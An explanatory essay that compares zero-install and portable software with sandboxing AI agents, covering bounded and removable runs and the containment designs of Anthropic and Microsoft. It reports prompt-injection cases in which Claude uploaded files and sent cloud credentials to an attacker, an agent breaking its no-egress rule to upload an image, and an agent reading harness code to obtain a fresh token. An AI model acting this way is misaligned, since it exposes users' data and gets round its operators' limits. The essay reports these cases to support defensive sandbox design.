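# Zero-install and portable software as a model for sandboxed, removable AI agents

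## What portable software promises and what deploying an agent involves

Zero-install and portable applications run without changing the operating system's configuration. When someone asks for a zero-install application, a small tool fetches it, caches it in a separate directory, and runs it from there, with no installation step. A portable application keeps its code and settings in one folder, often on a USB stick. Removing either kind mostly means deleting a folder.

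An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. Many agents work directly on their users' computers, where they edit files and run commands. People who deploy an agent this way want to know what it can change and to be able to remove it later. Portable software comes close to offering both for ordinary programs, and the question is how far its designs carry over to agents. The host is the computer on which the application or agent runs, including its operating system, files and settings.

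### What an ordinary installation changes

Copying a program's files onto the disk is only a small part of installing it. On Windows, an operating system component called Windows Installer does much of the work. According to *Windows Installer Capabilities* (Helm, 2004), it also adds Start menu shortcuts, sets file associations (which determine which application opens which type of file), registers the application's components, and writes initial settings into the Windows registry, the central database where Windows and its programs keep their configuration. Microsoft's *Standard actions reference* gives a much longer list, which includes registering and starting services (background programs that Windows can launch at every boot), adding fonts, changing environment variables, and asking the user to restart the machine.

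An installer can change several parts of a system. The software company Appeon, for example, documents that its installer writes registry keys for both the current user and the whole machine. The installer also updates the search paths, which are the lists of folders where the operating system looks for a program when someone types its name.

Linux has no registry, but its package managers put files from many programs into shared directories such as `/usr/bin` under short names. *Security*, written for the open-source software distribution project Zero Install, warns that if one user installs a malicious copy of the image editor Gimp, another user may run it, believing it is the real one. Installation scripts also typically run as root, the administrator account that can change anything on the machine. According to *Security*, with every common package format, users can't know whether installing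 an unfamiliar package will add a service to the boot sequence, break another program or reformat the hard disk.

Because these changes affect locations that many programs share, undoing them is a separate task that often goes unfinished. Microsoft's *Removing Stranded Files* gives several reasons a file can survive an uninstall: the developer marked its component as permanent, another installed program still uses it, or an old entry in the registry's count of shared files keeps it in place. To keep a program's registration out of the registry, a developer must remove four actions from the installation package, according to Microsoft's *Adding and Removing an Application and Leaving No Trace in the Registry*. The program then no longer appears in the Windows list of programs to remove.

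### Three properties in the word "isolated"

Zero Install avoids most of this by unpacking each program into a separate directory inside its own cache, without running any of the downloaded code. Zero Install's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as "no install step, only the running step". PortableApps.com, which publishes a large collection of portable Windows programs, sets out its guidelines in *What is a portable app?*. Under these guidelines, a portable app sits in a single directory, does not interfere with software installed on the PC, and leaves behind no files or registry entries except those that Windows generates automatically.

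People tend to call such software isolated, and the word runs together three properties that can come apart:

- **Clean installation.** Putting the program on the host changes nothing outside the program's own folder.
- **Confinement.** A sandbox, meaning an enforced limit on what a running program can read, write or contact, restricts the program while it works.
- **Clean removal.** The program leaves no residue, which is whatever remains on the host or elsewhere after someone removes it.

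BleachBit, a free disk cleaner, shows that a program can be easy to remove without being confined. Its portable edition runs from a USB stick without installation. It clears data that other programs have stored, including caches, cookies, browsing history and logs, and can shred files so that nobody can recover them. Debian's *BLEACHBIT(1)*, the manual page for the Linux version, describes the option that starts the cleaning as one to "delete files and make other permanent changes". A user can remove BleachBit by deleting its folder, but this doesn't restore the browsing history it cleared. BleachBit needs access to other programs' files to do its job.

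Zero Install's developers tell users in the documentation, "Security when running programs is your problem", and recommend adding a sandbox. They concede that a malicious program called wipe-my-files would do just as much damage if fetched through Zero Install as if downloaded from the web and run by hand. Removal is also slightly incomplete. If a user has added a program to the Start menu, the entry remains after the cached copy is deleted, and clicking it brings up an offer to download the program again.

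Conversely, some programs run in a sandbox but need root access to install. Their installers can change anything on the machine before the sandbox takes effect, so the sandbox protects the machine much less than it appears to.

### What an agent does on the host

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and applies permissions. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as to read a file or run a command. Anthropic describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

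Anthropic's developer documentation describes a short task in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`, a code file. The model requests a run of the project's tests, and the harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of `auth.ts` and its test file, and the harness returns both. Next, the model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and a second test run, in which all three tests pass. Finally, the model sends a message with no tool call, reporting that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends.

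The user named a goal, but nobody specified those steps beforehand. The model chose each one based on the result of the previous one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that the primary output is often the code the agent writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its closing message.

That task was small and ended cleanly, but the same machinery can do much more, because harnesses usually include a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands with the user's own privileges. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, to system files, other documents or secrets such as passwords. In one case an agent tried to delete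 a file named "~", but the shell reads that character as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. The 42% figure suggests that the project folder doesn't by itself contain the damage, but it doesn't measure how often agents cause such harm in ordinary use, because the sample includes only reports of things that went wrong.

The harness itself can be a fairly modest piece of software. Claude Code installs on Windows without administrator rights, according to Anthropic's *Advanced setup*, and its standard installer puts the program files under the user's home directory. Removing it takes separate steps for the program, the user's settings and stored state, and the settings inside each project. This is less tidy than deleting one folder, but it is still much closer to a portable application than to the installers described above. However, deleting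 the harness doesn't reverse any of the edits the agent made through it. In this respect an agent is more like BleachBit than a portable text editor, because most of its important effects are on files that aren't its own.

### Bounded runs and removable runs

To distinguish these properties, let W be the write set of a run, all the places on the host that the program or agent changes. Let B be the permitted area, the places it is allowed to change.

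- A run is **bounded** if W lies inside B, or in symbols W ⊆ B.
- A run is **removable** if deleting B leaves everything else on the host as it was before the run.

Every bounded run is removable in this sense, because it changes nothing outside B. But a removable run need not be bounded. Some portable applications change a registry entry while they run and restore the old value when they close. The entry is in W but outside B, so the run is not bounded, yet deleting B afterwards leaves the rest of the host as it was before the run. BleachBit's run is neither bounded nor removable if B is the BleachBit folder.

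If B is the project folder, the test-fixing run is not bounded, even when nothing goes wrong. W contains `auth.ts`, anything the tests write, and a transcript, because Claude Code, as Anthropic documents, by default records everything that passes through a tool in a file under the user's home directory. Enlarging B to include the transcript directory makes the run bounded, and therefore removable, provided the tests write nothing elsewhere, but deleting B would also delete the user's project.

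That difficulty hardly arises for a portable application, whose folder holds only the application and the data its user chose to keep there. An agent's permitted area nearly always includes a workspace, the folder of the user's own files that the agent may work on, and the user can seldom delete that folder. Keeping an agent within bounds also does not protect the workspace, since an agent that ruins every file there and touches nothing else still satisfies W ⊆ B. Zhong and colleagues likewise point out that sandboxes cannot prevent misuse of the files inside them.

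Both definitions cover only changes on the host. Reading a file adds nothing to W, even if the file holds a password. An external effect, which is a change outside the host such as a sent message, a payment or a record in an online service, is also not part of W, and deleting B does not undo it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case where hidden instructions in a workspace file led Claude to upload other files from that workspace to an attacker's account. The upload went through a network address that the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. Such a run can be bounded and removable even though the attacker still has the files.

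### Three views and three questions

The three main views on how to contain an agent differ over which kind of limit to rely on most. The first is to limit the environment. Anthropic's engineers put most of their effort into sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls, to cap the damage an agent can do whatever it attempts. The second is to hold changes back for review. Zhong and colleagues propose a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts or discards them. The third is to limit the agent's authority, meaning everything it can bring about with the access and credentials it holds. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) warns that a single unrestricted shell command can read secrets, install packages or reach the network with all the user's privileges.

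These views differ on three questions. The first is whether anyone can know in advance where an agent will make changes. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox for agents, gives a reason for doubt: "Agent behavior is generated, not known in advance." The second is whether anyone can undo an effect once it has left the machine. The third is what remains, on the host and elsewhere, after the user removes the agent.

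## How zero-install, portable and virtualised applications keep changes in one place

Zero Install keeps each program in a directory that nothing else uses. PortableApps.com lets a program write to shared places such as the registry, provided those changes are reversed when it closes. Application virtualisation adds a layer that intercepts a program's file and registry calls and redirects them to private storage.

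*Desktop Integration Management for Portable, Zero-Install and Virtualized Applications* (Eicher, 2011) treats portable applications as a special kind of zero-install application, and virtualised applications as ordinary programs that a virtualisation tool has made zero-install or portable. A zero-install application that isn't portable may store its settings in the user's profile, so deleting the code doesn't remove them.

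The designs differ most in how much someone has to know in advance about where the program will make changes. That makes them a useful test for agents, whose changes are hard to list beforehand.

### One directory for each version

A Zero Install user asks for a program by its web address. The address leads to a feed, a file that lists the program's versions and the other components each one needs. The feed also gives each version's cryptographic digest, a short value computed from that version's contents. Cryptographers believe it is infeasible to construct different contents with the same digest.

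Suppose someone asks to run `gimp.org/gimp`. Zero Install's *Design* and Eicher's thesis together describe what happens next:

1. Zero Install reads the feed and selects a version of the program and of each component it needs, following the user's preferences.
2. It looks in its cache for a directory named after each selected version's digest.
3. If a directory is missing, it downloads the archive and unpacks it. It then writes a manifest, which lists every file with its own hash, and computes the digest from that manifest.
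4. If the digest matches the one in the feed, the unpacked directory goes into the cache under that name.
5. Zero Install starts the program and sets environment variables for that process alone, so that the program can find its components.

Because unpacking runs none of the downloaded code, the program's author can't make the installation write anywhere else. Two versions of the same program can't overwrite each other, since each has its own directory.

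Deleting Zero Install's cache is harmless because it contains only copies of things that Zero Install can fetch again. If a user deletes the whole cache and then clicks on a program, Zero Install offers to download the program again. Users aren't supposed to edit anything in the cache, so they don't lose any work. Deleting an agent's workspace would lose work, because it's full of files that exist nowhere else.

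The digests also let people who distrust each other share one cache. Zero Install's *Sharing downloads between users* gives an example in which Alice runs a file manager called ROX-Filer. Her copy of Zero Install downloads it and passes it to a helper program, which has permission to write to the shared cache. The helper computes the digest itself and stores the directory with the digest as its name. When Bob, who uses the same computer, asks for the same version, Zero Install finds the directory and skips the download.

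Charlie, who is malicious, might try to store an altered copy under the expected name first. The helper rejects it because the contents don't match the name. Charlie can still store the altered copy under its own digest, but this is of little use to him because Alice's and Bob's feeds never point to that name.

Cache sharing is experimental on Linux and off by default, and the developers still want to check what happens if a user changes a directory while the helper is adding it. Ordinary users can't remove anything from the shared cache, so a program stays on the machine until an administrator deletes it.

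The digest only shows that a copy matches its feed. Charlie could still publish his version at his own address, and if a careless user requested and ran it, Zero Install would not confine it.

### Restoring the host when the program closes

PortableApps.com deals with some of what happens after a program starts. *PortableApps.com Format* (2026), the project's current specification, gives each program one folder with three subfolders. `App` holds the program's code, `Data` holds the user's settings, and `Other` holds help files and source code. An upgrade replaces `App` and `Other` but by default leaves `Data` alone.

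Many Windows programs, however, keep their settings in the registry, and changing that would mean rewriting them. To avoid this, the specification lets a portable app modify the registry and local files while it runs, as long as they are "returned to their pre-run state on exit".

The PortableApps.com Launcher, a general-purpose program that starts the application, does the restoring. According to its manual's *Overview*, it "needs to be told by a developer what to do". It gets its instructions from a text file written by the packager, the person who makes the program portable. If the program keeps its settings under the registry key `HKCU\Software\AppName`, the packager adds a line with that key. *Dealing with the registry*, another page of the manual, describes how the launcher uses it:

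1. If the host already has the key, usually because someone installed the same program there, the launcher backs it up.
2. The launcher loads the user's portable settings into the registry from a file in `Data`.
3. The program runs, reading and writing the key as it normally would.
4. When the program closes, the launcher saves the key to `Data` again and restores whatever the host had before.

The launcher does this only for the keys on the list. If a program stores its settings one level deeper, under its publisher's name, an empty publisher key stays behind unless the packager adds a line to remove it. The manual advises packagers to monitor the registry for changes unless they know exactly what the program will alter, but a trial run can miss a key that the program writes only when someone uses an obscure feature.

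A mistake in the list can do more harm than leaving clutter. In *More about PAL ini syntax*, a thread on the PortableApps.com forum, Devildevilscle described running a home-made portable app on a friend's laptop that already had the same program installed. Hours later the friend phoned to say the installed copy no longer worked properly. The packager's file contained an instruction to delete the program's registry key on exit, even if the key had been there at the start. Chris Morgan, the launcher's developer, replied that packagers shouldn't use that instruction. After the packager switched to the ordinary backup and restore, installed copies on other computers kept their settings. Nobody confirmed the cause of the problem on the friend's laptop, but deleting the key would explain it.

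The method also relies on the program closing normally. If someone pulls out the USB stick while the program is running, the launcher can't finish restoring the host.

### Redirecting what a program writes

Application virtualisation lets a program keep writing to its usual locations while the changes are stored elsewhere. *PDS*, a 2005 paper by Alpern, Auerbach and colleagues, describes the Progressive Deployment System, a prototype that IBM built to deliver Windows programs on demand. An engineer installs the program normally on a clean machine and lists everything the installation added, including files and registry entries. PDS packages these additions as an image of the installed program.

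On the user's machine, PDS intercepts a limited set of Windows calls, mainly those that open files, use the registry, load code libraries or start processes. It checks whether the requested path or registry key belongs to the image. If it doesn't, the call goes to Windows unchanged. If it does, what happens next depends on how the program wants to use the file:

- To read a file, the program gets the stored copy in PDS's cache.
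- To modify a file, it gets a private copy in a "shadow area" that belongs to that program. PDS makes this copy once and uses it from then on.

The program runs as if it were fully installed, but the installation is invisible to other software on the machine. Redirection also added little delay. The programming tool Eclipse took 12.9 seconds to start under PDS and 12.6 seconds without it.

PDS was not designed to confine programs. Alpern and colleagues call it a "porous isolation model" and did not isolate network access or communication between programs, so that software from different suppliers could work together on one machine. If a program running under PDS saves over a user's spreadsheet, it changes the real file, because the spreadsheet isn't part of the image. Like the PortableApps.com Launcher, PDS also depends on a list made in advance. Engineers compiled the list by hand, and anything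 they left out caused an error that appeared only when someone ran the program.

The Featherweight Virtual Machine doesn't need such a list because it redirects every change a program makes to files or the registry, wherever they are. Nanda and Chiueh proposed it in *A Survey on Virtualization Technologies* for trying out untrusted Windows programs. At first, the host's files and registry are visible to a program inside the virtual machine. When the program opens an existing file for writing, the system copies the file into a private area and gives the program the copy. If the program creates `C:\newfile.exe`, the system stores that file under a path beginning with the virtual machine's name. The system also logs deletions, so that a deleted file can be hidden from the program while staying on the host.

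Background services make it harder to keep a program's changes in one place. A program can have Windows start a service, which then makes changes from a process the program didn't launch directly. The Featherweight Virtual Machine intercepts the request and adds the virtual machine's name to the service's name, so it can trace the service's changes back to the right virtual machine. Without this step, a program could bypass redirection by having another part of Windows write the changes.

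Nanda and Chiueh used the design to offer clean uninstallation. When a user opens an installer, the system automatically runs it in a new virtual machine, which captures everything the installer does, including any spyware it installs. To uninstall the program, the user deletes the virtual machine. This should work even if the installer's removal script is badly written or missing. The tests in the survey measured speed, but did not check for leftovers. Adobe's PDF reader, for example, took about 0.6 seconds longer to open the first time and 0.1 seconds longer after that.

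A drawback of redirecting everything is that the system also captures changes the user wants to keep. If someone edits a report inside the virtual machine, the new version exists only there until they merge it into the host. Under this arrangement, called one-way isolation, a program can read from the host but its writes stay inside the virtual machine. The program can still misuse what it reads. Nanda and Chiueh suggest hiding the user's home directory from downloaded code, so that a virus can't send itself to everyone in the address book.

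### Traces on Windows hosts

Forensic researchers have tested what portable software leaves behind on a computer, because investigators want to know what someone did there with programs run from a USB stick. In *Tracing Forensic Artifacts from USB-Bound Computing Environments on Windows Hosts* (2016), Collie tested four products, including the PortableApps.com suite. Each test began with a fresh copy of Windows XP or Windows 7 on a wiped disk. Collie plugged in the stick, carried out one of six everyday tasks, such as copying a file, writing a document or searching the web, then captured the computer's memory, cut the power and examined the disk.

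The results for PortableApps.com on Windows 7 show that most of the traces came from the operating system:

| What Collie looked for | What was on the host's disk | What wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The USB stick | Its type, serial number and drive letter | Windows, when the stick was connected |
| Programs run from the stick | The full path of each program | Windows, in a registry record called UserAssist |
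| A document saved to the stick | A shortcut file with the document's name and location | Windows, which makes such shortcuts for opened files |
| Use of the portable browser | Deleted folders with nothing in them | The browser or its launcher |
| Web search terms | Nothing (they were on the stick) | The browser, in its own folder |

One of the programs Collie ran was Eraser, a tool for deleting files, and Windows kept a record of its name and path.

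The software mostly worked as its designers intended. The browser's data went to the stick, and the only leftovers that clearly came from the portable software were some empty folders, which it had tried to delete. PortableApps.com's guidelines make an exception for the records that Windows keeps. According to *Dealing with the registry*, packagers can safely ignore UserAssist and the lists of recently opened and saved files, which are among the places where Collie found evidence.

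Other researchers got less favourable results for browsers. *Portable Web Browser Forensics* (Marrington, Baggili and colleagues, 2013) compared the portable and installed versions of Google Chrome, in normal and private browsing modes, and found that portable Chrome left traces of browsing on the host's hard disk. This needn't conflict with Collie's result, because Collie tested Firefox and looked specifically for search terms. *Forensics Analysis of Privacy of Portable Web Browsers* (Ghafarian, 2016) examined memory, temporary files and the registry after sessions with portable Firefox, Chrome, Safari and Opera, and concluded that these browsers don't give users the privacy they expect.

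Packagers cannot control some of this evidence. *Web browser artefacts in private and portable modes* (2016) reports that investigators can recover evidence of every browser tested, wherever it runs from, using memory dumps, hibernation files and page files. Windows writes hibernation and page files when it moves the contents of memory to disk, so fragments of a program's data can end up elsewhere even if the program keeps all its own files in one folder.

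Portable software usually suits someone who wants the computer to work as it did before, because an entry in UserAssist doesn't change how other programs behave. It works badly for someone who wants to hide that they used the program. Hardly any portable program on Windows meets the strict definition of a removable run.

Developers can run this kind of test themselves. For *Forensic Analysis of the Tor Browser Bundle*, researchers used and then deleted a self-contained browser built for anonymity, and compared copies of the system to see what remained. They opened a ticket in the project's bug tracker for each issue they found. Such a test supports a claim of clean removal better than the design alone does, and developers could test an agent's harness the same way.

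### What users give up on the desktop

Keeping a program's changes in one place means giving up some useful changes that an ordinary installer makes. These changes let a user double-click a document to open it in the right program, or click an email address on a web page to start a message. Eicher calls this desktop integration and set out to add it to Zero Install without losing the benefits of the design.

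Eicher's approach separates what a program can do from what the user wants it to do. The feed might list a file type that a program can open, but Zero Install makes the program the default for that type only if the user chooses it. Zero Install records all its changes so that it can undo them later. In tests of everyday tasks, such as opening saved documents and following links between a browser and a mail program, the results matched those of ordinary installation, apart from a delay and a Zero Install window at startup. The delay averaged about 1.4 seconds across five programs.

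Eicher couldn't reproduce integration through browser plug-ins or through right-click menus that change with a file's contents. These menus need a program's code to run inside another process that has already started, but Zero Install can only supply components to programs it launches itself.

Programs that change the desktop while running caused more trouble. A browser might register itself as the default using its current location in the cache, and that entry would still point to the old version after an update. Eicher tried to correct such entries by intercepting the programs' calls to Windows. Four of the seven programs tested with this feature crashed, including Firefox and LibreOffice, and Eicher judged it unready for everyday use.

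Full virtualisation avoids the stale entries, but as Eicher points out, the integration then has no effect. When the program tries to become the default browser, it changes only its private copy of the registry, which the rest of the desktop doesn't use. More generally, a change can't stay private to one program if other programs need it. This matters more for agents than for browsers, because people often use agents to change things that other programs will use.

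### Adding a sandbox to Zero Install

None of these designs gives a user much protection from a hostile program. In 2010 Thomas Leonard, who created Zero Install, published ebox, a proof of concept that added some protection. According to Zero Install's *ebox*, the project is meant to solve only "the installation part of this problem" and rely on existing sandboxes for the rest.

With ebox, the user gives the program's address and names a new directory, such as `edit` for a text editor. The program's code goes into the Zero Install cache as usual, while the new directory holds its settings and a script to start it. Leonard explains in *AppDirs for config and sandboxing* that moving the code to the cache leaves the directory nearly empty, so it can serve as the one place where the program is free to read and write. A user who wants two separate copies of a chat program can create two directories,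 and the copies will share their code but be unable to access each other's data.

The editor can open a file outside its directory only if the user selects it in a file dialog or names it on the command line. Selecting the file grants access, so there is no separate permission prompt. The same idea is relevant to deciding how much authority to give an agent. The chat program has to ask for network access, which is a separate permission, and ebox can store the answer in the program's directory so that the user isn't asked every time.

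Leonard also challenged people to break the sandbox by writing a program that could read or change `precious.txt`, an ordinary file in his home directory. He promised to install the program and try it, and even to approve its signing key if Zero Install warned him about it, but he wouldn't open `precious.txt` in it. The project's page lists no successful attack, but this is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, since nobody knows how many people tried.

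Ebox's main limitation is that it works only for programs written in E, a programming language with its own security features. Leonard chose E because sandboxes that could handle any program were hard to deploy or available only on certain systems, but he acknowledged that ebox would need a general sandbox of that kind to be useful. Ebox also doesn't stop a program from using up processor time or opening endless windows.

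Within those limits, ebox combines clean installation, confinement and fairly clean removal. Deleting the program's directory removes its settings, data and the permissions stored there, leaving only cached code, which Zero Install can download again. Any file the user opened and saved in the editor keeps its changes, as the user would expect.

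## The case for bounding an agent by its environment

An operating system can stop an agent from writing outside one folder, even though nobody can be sure what the agent will try to do. Because this limit is enforced outside the model, it applies whether the agent is working well, has misunderstood its task or is following an attacker's instructions. Whoever deploys the agent can therefore set the permitted area, B, without predicting where the agent will try to make changes.

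The PortableApps.com Launcher can restore only what its packager listed. A sandbox instead lists what the agent may alter and blocks changes to everything else. If that list omits something the agent needs, a command fails but the host is unchanged.

Anthropic's engineers set out this argument in May 2026. They split the risk of deploying an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. The engineers recommend limiting the environment before adding defences in the model, which affect only what an agent tends to do. On a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 adaptive attempts, the success rate was 5–6%.

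The model's own defences did much worse in an exercise inside the company in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter had nothing suspicious to catch. Blocking the outgoing connection would have worked regardless of who had asked or why.

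Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent team reached a similar position in August 2026, after a year of running an agent that investigates and fixes problems in cloud systems. "If the environment permits it, the agent will eventually do it," they write. The incidents that changed their design involved no attacker. In one, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for viewing images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. Its prompt prohibited sending data out, but the network allowed the upload. The picture was a test image, but the agent could have done the same with a customer's data.

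### Sandboxes built into the operating system

The lightest boundaries use the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files and network connections. With Landlock, a Linux feature, a process gives the kernel a set of rules, such as permission to read and run anything under `/usr` and to connect only to port 53 (Salaün 2026, *Landlock*). The kernel then denies all other access of the kinds the rules cover.

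Setting this up doesn't require administrator rights. The process can add restrictions later but can't remove any, and every process it starts inherits them. Inheritance is important for agents because a single command, such as installing a package, may launch many other programs.

Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux for the same purpose. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can by default read nearly all files on the computer, write only to the working directory and its subfolders, and contact only approved internet domains. The command's network traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each domain name.

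Commands have broad read access by default, including to private keys in the home directory unless the user blocks the relevant folder. Anthropic therefore warns that file limits and network limits work only together. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send the keys out, and without file limits it could alter the system to regain network access.

This sandbox also covers only part of the agent. The harness's own file-reading and editing tools run outside it, as do local MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Because of these gaps, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. A separate package, the sandbox runtime, puts the whole Claude Code process inside the same kind of boundary.

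Some defaults favour keeping the user's work going. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox itself can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can change both settings, but anyone who keeps the defaults may have less protection than the word "sandbox" suggests.

### Containers with a kernel of their own

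A container gives a program its own view of the filesystem, running processes and network. The program can use a folder on the host only if someone mounts it (makes it available inside the container). But in an ordinary container, the program still sends its system calls (requests to the kernel) directly to the host's kernel.

gVisor, an open-source project, puts a second kernel in between. When a program asks for its own process number, for example, gVisor intercepts the call and answers from its own table of processes, without involving the host. For some other requests it makes limited calls to the host's kernel, but it never passes the program's own calls through. To break out, according to gVisor's introduction to its security design, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels at once, and they share no code.

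This separation can make programs slower. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* puts the slowdown at close to zero for pure computation and about twofold for simple system calls. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

A container's configuration determines what an agent inside it can reach. Anthropic gives a strict example in which both the user's code and the container's system files are read-only. The agent can analyse the code, but it can write only to temporary folders in memory, which disappear when the container stops. Its only connection to the outside is through a proxy on the host, which can add passwords or keys to requests so that the agent never holds them.

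### Virtual machines with selected folders

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Software inside can access the virtual machine's own disk and any folders that someone has mounted from the host. Small virtual machines called microVMs start faster because they leave out unnecessary simulated devices. One microVM, Firecracker, can start in under 125 milliseconds. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the code that simulates devices.

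Microsoft's team chose a separate microVM for each agent because containers share the host's kernel. Their first design ran the harness on the same machine as the code the agent wrote. When its GitHub access token expired during an early test, the agent read the harness's source code, worked out how to request a new token, prompted a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new token for later use.

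The team now keeps the model's reasoning and the harness in a separate, trusted system. Code the model writes runs in the microVM, where the agent can install packages, start processes and change files freely. The microVM can reach only approved network destinations, and the agent can't edit the list from inside.

The table compares one configuration of each kind. The virtual machine is the original design of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work.

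| Boundary | What the agent can read | What it can write | What it can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code's defaults for commands) | Nearly the whole computer | The working directory | Approved domains |
| Container (Anthropic's strict example) | The mounted code and the container's own files | Temporary folders in memory | Whatever the proxy allows |
| Virtual machine (Cowork's original design) | The mounted folders and the virtual machine's own disk | The same places, except folders mounted read-only | Approved domains |

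Containers and virtual machines keep two useful features of portable software. They store an agent's changes, such as installed packages or new system settings, in their own files, much as the Progressive Deployment System sent a program's changes to a shadow area. They can also be deleted and recreated, like Zero Install's cache, provided they don't hold the only copy of anything important.

Enforcing boundaries during the run is largely new. Ebox did it, but only for programs written in E. The boundaries described here work for programs in any language, including ones the agent has just written.

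The mounted workspace is the exception, because changes there go directly to the user's files. Cowork lets people mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. The last option prevents mistaken deletions, but the agent can still destroy a document's contents by overwriting them.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. In claude.ai, the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a new filesystem for each session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the agent leaves nothing there to clean up. It also can't work on the user's own files, which rules out much of what people want an agent for.

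Claude Code has to use the developer's files, command line and network. At launch it could read files freely but asked permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, but the engineers also found that within weeks people were paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

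The company then added the operating-system sandbox, where Claude can mostly work without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure measures the drop in interruptions, not the harm the sandbox prevents. It indirectly supports the case for bounding an agent by its environment, because people have fewer questions to consider when the boundary removes most of the routine ones.

Experienced users were already approving actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. The engineers doubt that such supervision will remain a good safeguard, because it gets harder to notice an agent going off course as its commands become more ambitious.

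In a later feature called auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This model blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

Cowork's users are less likely to understand shell commands, so asking them to approve each one would offer little protection. The engineers instead gave Cowork a virtual machine whose limits are always on. The virtual machine could access only the workspace the user had selected and the `.claude` folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store.

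At first the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside could make an exception. In Claude Code, an outside process decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox. A tired user's click or a persuasive instruction from an attacker can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

The stronger boundary made it harder for companies to monitor their employees' computers. Their security software watches files and processes on the host for signs of an attack, but it can't inspect the inside of the virtual machine, so all of Cowork appears as a single hypervisor process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An administrator who chooses a sandbox for employees therefore gives up some ability to detect problems in return for a better chance of containing them.

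### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

Cowork originally came close to being a portable application. The agent loop, the code it ran and the packages it installed were all in one virtual machine. Deleting that machine would have removed most of the agent, though not the desktop app, the `.claude` folder or any edits to the workspace.

Anthropic gave up this arrangement because it was unreliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, and Claude couldn't help because it ran inside the machine. The engineers moved the agent loop to the host, so Claude can now respond and help find the fault even if the virtual machine crashes.

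They also moved local MCP servers to the host. Inside the virtual machine, these servers were harder to audit and tended to break when the machine was updated. Some could not work there at all because they needed to interact with a database or other program on the host. Cowork now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent loop, file reads and writes in connected folders, web fetches and local MCP servers from plugins all run directly on the user's computer, where the application's permission system controls access. Only shell commands and code that Claude writes still run in the virtual machine.

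Anthropic judges the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still limits the code that the agent runs. This argument is reasonable for code, which can do the widest range of things, but less convincing for file edits, which now depend on the application's own permission checks rather than the hypervisor. Anthropic's engineers also warn that the parts a company builds itself are often the weakest.

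The change makes it harder to describe Cowork as an agent in one removable box. Deleting the virtual machine still removes the packages and temporary files inside it, but the loop and the local tool servers are outside it. A server on the host may have its own files and settings, which the user has to remove separately. If the server can write outside the workspace, the virtual machine no longer guarantees that the whole run stays within B.

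Splitting an agent this way can also improve security. Microsoft's team put the harness outside the microVM so that code written by the model couldn't read or alter it. Anthropic chose a similar layout mainly for reliability. In both cases the virtual machine contains the agent's code, but its other parts need separate protection.

Anthropic now runs Cowork in the cloud for some users, which moves the loop off their computers. However, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, sessions still need the desktop app on the user's computer to reach local folders and local MCP servers.

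### Making sandboxes easier to use

A boundary protects only the people who use it. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of these, 38.2% were running their agents in a sandbox or other isolated environment, and 51.5% had never done so. The sample was small and informal. A third of the agent users worked in security, so isolation is probably less common among developers in general.

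The most common reason people gave for never using a sandbox was that they had never considered it, which 21 of 35 selected. Of 33 people who had used one, eight had trouble setting up their tools again, eight had trouble getting network connections to work, and seven had trouble sharing files between the sandbox and the host.

Sandlock is designed to make sandboxing quick enough for an agent that runs many short commands. It works on Linux without administrator rights. The kernel uses Landlock and a system-call filter to enforce rules that the user can state beforehand, such as which folders a command may write to. A supervising process handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run. For example, it can allow network access while a package is being installed and withdraw it when the tests begin.

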